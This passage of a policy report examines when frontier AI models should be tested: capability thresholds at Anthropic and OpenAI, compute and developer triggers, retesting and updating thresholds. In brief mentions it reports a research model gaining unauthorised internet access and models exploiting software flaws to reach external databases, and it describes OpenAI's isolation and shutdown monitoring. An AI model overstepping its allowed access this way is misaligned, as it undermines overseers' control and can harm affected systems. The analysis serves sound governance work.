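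That threshold is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The model meets the threshold if it can replace that specialist from start to finish.

No company can test this directly. Anthropic gave teams of experts difficult scientific tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests:

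| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feasibility of the plans | No report scored above 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 for bacteriophages, 14 of 16 for rare earths |
| Quality of the model's judgement | It cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were |

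The results were mixed. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so the model seems to have saved most of the time the work would otherwise have taken. The estimated saving was also much larger than with Opus 5.5. But even the best plans looked impractical. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at telling which technical details mattered. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

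That decision was reasonable, since a model whose plans don't work is a poor substitute for a specialist. But it rests on judgement at every stage. The graders and participants estimated what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than the comparison group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The feasibility scores rate only written plans. Anthropic then had to infer from results on bacteriophages and rare earths what the model could do for someone designing a weapon.

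The participants also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. Anthropic says these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's abilities. This is a possible elicitation gap, because a team with a better scaffold might have gotten better plans from the same model.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2. He objects that Anthropic gathers data, sees the numbers rise and then decides intuitively, without explaining how high they would have had to be to change its decision. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is not convinced that this method "will catch that day in advance".

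His doubt is well founded, because planning a weapon is another all-or-nothing task. The feasibility score could stay low until a model overcame its last weakness, so comparing each model with its predecessor would give little warning of the jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its sabotage assessment, which is that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

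When Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off alarms well below the real danger, and that its best tests change often. These are good reasons not to let one score decide the outcome, but weaker reasons not to name a score that would start a closer look. For example, Anthropic could say beforehand that any plan rated 5 out of 10 for feasibility would lead to a longer trial with better tools.

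Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition in May 2026, less than six months before the decision, to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

### A threshold that Anthropic crossed by forecast

Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI abilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

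In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the filing was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, while the system card was about one model.

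Like a compute trigger, a forecast can give warning before a dangerous model exists. But outsiders can check a forecast much less easily than compute, and no test of a single model can show whether the forecast is right. Anthropic admitted in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it liked. In July it narrowed the definition so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

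Mowshowitz disagreed with the finding on Mythos 5.2. He cited METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times. The 1.9 figure is close to two, but faster research may not improve abilities by the same multiple, and the policy warns against equating them.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are also unclear. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A finding about the company's overall progress does not obviously meet that condition. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its policy always allows a pause but requires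 one in only a few circumstances.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and stage reviews

Test results can change what a company does, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model was "Critical" in cybersecurity. The company acted before it had proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework.

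OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model with stronger safeguards. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports the rating. "Cannot rule out" is a useful trigger because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If safeguards required proof that a model was dangerous, poor elicitation would delay them.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for research, staff use and release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

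| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated training without live internet access |
| Use by staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Release | Protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale |

During research at OpenAI, monitoring automatically stops a job if the model reaches the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

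A change of stage is a good trigger because it is easy to recognise, does not depend on compute or a benchmark, and applies before staff start using the model. Anthropic's August Risk Report also describes a review before internal use. But a stage review can't detect dangers that arise while a model is still in research, which is why OpenAI relies on isolation there. A released model also doesn't change stage when it gets a better scaffold, so OpenAI still needs its framework's rule on significant changes to existing models.

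OpenAI wants developers to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It calls them an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

### What companies can do that regulators can't

A developer can test unfinished models, remove safeguards, fine-tune on dangerous tasks and run tests for weeks, while a state regulator under SB 53 mostly sees summaries.

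Outsiders are beginning to get similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that people from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment at the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes, cooling-off periods and publication. This could improve on METR's 2025 assessment, which METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but it is still a voluntary pilot, and OpenAI selected the assessors.

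Internal checks have sometimes delayed a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court about its interventions. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had requested more information before final reviews many other times. This is evidence that the committee has some independence, although the public can't judge whether it should have intervened more often.

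### Who sets the lines, and who can move them

AI companies choose their own thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the policy afterwards, even where laws such as SB 53 require them to follow the policies they publish.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with narrower ones. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

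It justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while competitors continued with weak protections, those competitors would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. On this view, people who read the old policy as an unbreakable promise had misunderstood it.

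OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but now allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable protections and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its own conditions, OpenAI can loosen its requirements only if it confirms that the danger has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

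In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic thought the 2025 version connected tests and safeguards more sensibly and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic did not consider the framework much of a commitment, because it did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

The argument from competition has some force against pauses and expensive safeguards, which can make a company lose its lead, but it is much weaker against testing. A company that tests on a fixed schedule loses some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, and it learns things that help it build better products. Anthropic seems to accept this in part, since it promises Risk Reports every three to six months whatever its competitors do. It could make equally unconditional promises about token budgets, fine-tuning and which results would lead to further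 tests.

Voluntary policies also do the least at the companies where testing is most needed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and a careful policy at Anthropic does not lead anyone to test those companies' models.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for outside rules. OpenAI wants mandatory national regulation based on capability. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. These third parties would need a low-effort way to choose among hundreds of models. A company that tests only its own few models hardly has this problem.

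## Combining triggers and deciding when to test again

Anyone choosing which of several hundred models to test will need more than one trigger, because each kind fails in a different way.

| Trigger | Emergent capabilities | Latent capabilities | Post-training | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Flags large models early | Cannot detect them | Barely registers it | Ignores it |
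| Benchmark score | Gives little warning of a jump | Misses many of them | Registers it if someone reruns the test | Counts only the scaffold used in the test |
| Elicited ability | Finds them once the model exists | Finds many, but not all | Registers it if testers start again | Counts the scaffolds that testers try |

Only the compute trigger can be applied before a model exists, and only the elicitation trigger is designed to find abilities that ordinary prompting misses. No trigger accounts for scaffolds built after testing. A testing law therefore has to combine triggers and specify when developers must test again.

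### A filter, a screen and a full test

Most writers on compute thresholds want regulators to use them only as a first step. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes using compute to select which models must undergo extensive risk assessments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as an initial filter, and bases high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, on capability thresholds and limits on estimated harm. Heim and Koessler point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a thorough ecological risk assessment.

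A short capability screen can come between the compute filter and the full tests. Suppose developers train 100 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Every developer reports its compute, models above the threshold go through an automated screen, and those that score high go on to full elicited testing.

| Stage | Models examined | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous models missed | Cost per model | Total cost |
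|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | 100 | 10 | 90 | 2 | $1,000 | $0.1 million |
| Short screen | 28 | 8 | 20 | 1 | $20,000 | $0.6 million |
| Full elicited tests | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 | $2 million | $24 million |

The process finds six of the ten dangerous models for about $24.7 million. Better tests alone could find at most eight, because the compute filter lets the other two through and nobody checks them again.

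A second route into testing can recover some of these misses. Suppose the regulator can send models below the compute threshold to the screen, much as the European Commission can designate a model under Article 51. It picks ten, including both of the dangerous ones. If the screen and the full tests work as well on these models as on the others, the averages are:

| Design | Full tests | Total cost | Dangerous models found |
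|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | 12 | $24.7 million | 6 |
| Three stages plus ten well-chosen designations | about 16 | $32.4 million | 7.5 |
| Short screen for all 100 models, then full tests | about 31 | $64.5 million | 7.5 |
| Full tests for all 100 models | 100 | $200 million | 8.6 |

Designation does as well as screening every model, at half the cost, but only because the regulator chose well which models to test. Testing ten models picked at random from the 72 below the threshold would cost more than $5 million and find an average of only 0.2 more dangerous models. To choose well, the regulator needs information about small models. Every developer in the example already reports its compute, so the regulator could ask for a few benchmark scores on the same form.

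The example probably overstates how well the screen works. A small model that relies on a lot of run-time compute would fall below the compute threshold, and a screen with a small token budget could also miss it. Designated models of this kind should get a larger budget or go straight to full testing.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, includes a second route of this kind. Regulators could consider a model just below the compute threshold, or one further below it with a new architecture, new types of input or output, or unusual projected capabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, any of which would be sufficient on its own. A specialised biological model could then qualify for testing even if its general scores were poor.

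A law that joins its conditions with "or" covers more models than one that joins them with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect them to match a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the second option and added a requirement that the compute for the original training cost more than $100 million. The May version would have missed fewer models that need testing, while the final version would have covered fewer that don't.

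In the example, false alarms at the last stage cost $10 million, the price of fully testing five harmless models. Brundage and colleagues mention letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. Exempting three of the five would save $6 million, but one mistaken exemption could leave a dangerous model untested.

### Triggers based on the developer

One of the two models that the compute filter missed might come from a company that also makes much larger ones, in which case a trigger based on the developer would cover it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest applying the law to large AI companies as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to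 in the current one.

They compare AI companies with banks. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. But a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers similarly keep changing their models and the systems around them.

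A developer trigger can cover unreleased models, new scaffolds and groups of small models that work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with two models: a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some. Separate tests might not show either to be very dangerous. A duty that covers the company's activities as a whole could require it to test the two together.

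This kind of trigger also avoids awkward questions about how to count compute. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its run-time compute become training compute? Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a law could answer such questions, but that states might answer them differently and companies might exploit the details.

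They also object to triggers based directly on dangerous abilities, because such triggers give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. This is a serious problem for elicitation triggers. A company above a spending threshold, by contrast, has to test regardless of what it finds, so it gains nothing by not looking.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of developer triggers, and cite DeepSeek as a small organisation with influential and potentially risky models. Measuring only AI research spending would answer their objection about large firms from other industries, but it could still miss a small developer like DeepSeek. A company could pay the compute costs of more than 160 training runs like DeepSeek-V3's, at about $6 million each, without spending $1 billion in a year.

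Research spending is still a better trigger than revenue, which SB 53 uses to impose heavier duties on some frontier developers. A well-funded start-up can spend billions of dollars on training before it earns much from customers. Spending plans also exist before training starts, although outsiders can't check them as easily as they can check a cloud bill.

Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous models from smaller developers spread widely, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

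They also consider a hybrid, in which a company that trains even one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP takes on duties for everything it does. This would close the gap in SB 53 that leaves out a large developer's smaller but highly capable models. The hybrid would need a separate compute or benchmark trigger for other developers. Large developers produce many versions of their models, so they would still need a short screen to decide which ones to test fully.

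### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular model with particular tools at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. For a hacking test, the assumptions might be that the model has had no further training, that its users have the same tools, and that nobody has found a much better way to elicit its abilities.

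A law can require new tests after any of five events, but only if someone is in a position to notice the event.

| Event | Who can observe it for a closed model | Who can observe it for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A set date arrives | Everyone | Everyone |
| The model gets more training | The developer | Whoever trains the copy |
| The model gets new tools or a new scaffold | The developer or the customer that builds them | Whoever builds them, and sometimes a hosting company |
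| An incident occurs | The victim, and often the developer | The victim, who may not know which model was involved |
| Elicitation methods improve | Researchers, then everyone once they publish | The same |

Dates are the easiest trigger to enforce, because an outsider can check a date much more easily than an increase in effective compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends combining a fixed period with a set increase in effective compute. It gives one company 0% for evaluation frequency because the company promised tests on an "ongoing basis" without specifying how often. But a short interval can make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its original three-month limit.

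A threshold for post-training compute is harder to choose. If a law required new tests whenever post-training used at least 10% as much compute as pre-training, it would not have covered the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which used far less compute but greatly improved the model's maths. A better rule would require developers to repeat the short screen at regular points during post-training and start full tests if the score rises sharply. The amount of compute used could then determine how often they run the screen.

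A new tool or scaffold should trigger a test of the whole system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends evaluating each update in the configuration people will use. That includes the model's stored memory, the rules for using its tools, and its workflows, since these can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. The survey also says the evaluation should be independent of the scores used to choose the update. If a developer tries 50 scaffolds and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score may be luck.

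Repeating every test after every small change would be impractical. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found. In between, they would report decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whether they call the result a new model, an update or a new product. Applying this approach to testing would avoid disputes over what counts as a new model, but developers and regulators would still have to settle which gains are substantial.

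Outsiders can detect some changes that a company doesn't announce. Brundage and colleagues describe stampr-AI, an early project that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its API. This can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. A regulator could use it to decide when to ask the developer for an explanation or a new screen.

An incident should lead to new tests if a model did something its earlier tests suggested it couldn't. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues report that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. But regulators will not hear about every case. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, for instance with adverse reactions to vaccines. If an incident report automatically led to expensive tests,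 developers would have another reason not to report incidents.

When elicitation improves, regulators need a way to decide which models to test again. They could try each new method on a few well-understood reference models. Suppose a model needs full testing once it succeeds in 30% of attempts at a hacking task, a level that already includes a safety margin. A model that scored 22% last year was exempt. If a new scaffold adds 12 points to the reference models' scores, last year's model might now reach 34%, and its developer should test it again. A model that scored 10% can probably wait, although a scaffold may help some models more than others.

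For models with open weights, the two events that matter most, further training and new scaffolds, often happen on private computers. A law can't base a duty on events that nobody responsible can see, but it can require the original developer to retest the published model on set dates and when better elicitation methods appear. It can also ask hosting companies to report altered versions that do unusually well on a screening test.

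Those later tests can warn network defenders and inform the decision to publish the next model, but most of the protection must come from tests before release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore suggests a lower compute threshold may make sense for open models, at least for some requirements.

### Who can change the threshold

The trigger will also go out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government had to raise the threshold repeatedly. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the metric itself eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

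| Way to update | Speed | Predictability | Exposure to legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Usually slowest | High | Low |
| Rule made by an agency | Months to years | Fairly high | Moderate, or high if the agency's powers are unclear |
| Automatic index | Immediate | High if the formula uses public figures | Low if the statute contains the formula |
| Regulator's decision on each model | Potentially days or weeks | Low without published criteria | High without clear legal authority |

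A legislature can change any part of the trigger, and courts have fewer grounds to overturn a statute than an agency's rule. But legislation is slow, and most legislators know little about training methods.

An agency can develop expertise and act more often, but a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish the final version, which takes several months to several years. White House review of significant rules typically adds several months, and a final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would have officials check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs to change.

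Congress can speed this up by setting a deadline or letting an agency issue a rule first and collect comments afterwards. Agencies can also skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day wait for limits on AI chip sales to China.

Regulators that can update a threshold may not do so. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold but had not committed to doing so as of April 2026. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey that found US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years".

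Courts can also stop an agency from updating a definition. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that motors of up to three horsepower counted as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* in 2024. A judge would now choose the better reading unless Congress had clearly given the department power to define the term.

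The legal risk is greatest when an agency replaces the metric. Suppose Congress let an agency update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model, and the agency used compute for ten years before switching to a capability test. Developers could argue that Congress never clearly authorised such an important change. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts require clear authorisation for decisions of great economic or political significance. A federal statute should therefore expressly allow the agency to change both the threshold and the metric. State agencies are subject to their own states' delegation rules.

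An automatic index avoids this procedure, but it can move the threshold in the wrong direction. If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, and that run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run is four times as big a year later, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶. But if better methods have cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ during that year, the threshold is now about 12 times too high.

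A law could instead lower the threshold by a fixed factor each year. At a factor of three, 10²⁶ FLOP would become about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Developers could plan for that, but if the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would by then be about 11 times too high. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 didn't require an estimate of the rate because it compared new models with a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. But as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported such a model, so there might have been nothing to compare new models with.

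US chemicals law has a different kind of self-updating definition. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any chemical not on it counts as new and needs permission. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that a definition of frontier models could likewise depend on how well regulators understand a model, so models would leave the category as they became familiar. But someone would have to judge whether a new model was similar enough to a familiar one, and a small change in training can matter a lot.

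Judging models one at a time is the fastest option and the hardest for developers to plan around. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal rules from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, developers can't know in advance what evidence will satisfy officials, even though the president's June 2026 order describes a voluntary process. Case-by-case judgment works better as a second route into testing, with published criteria, written reasons and a quick way to contest a decision.
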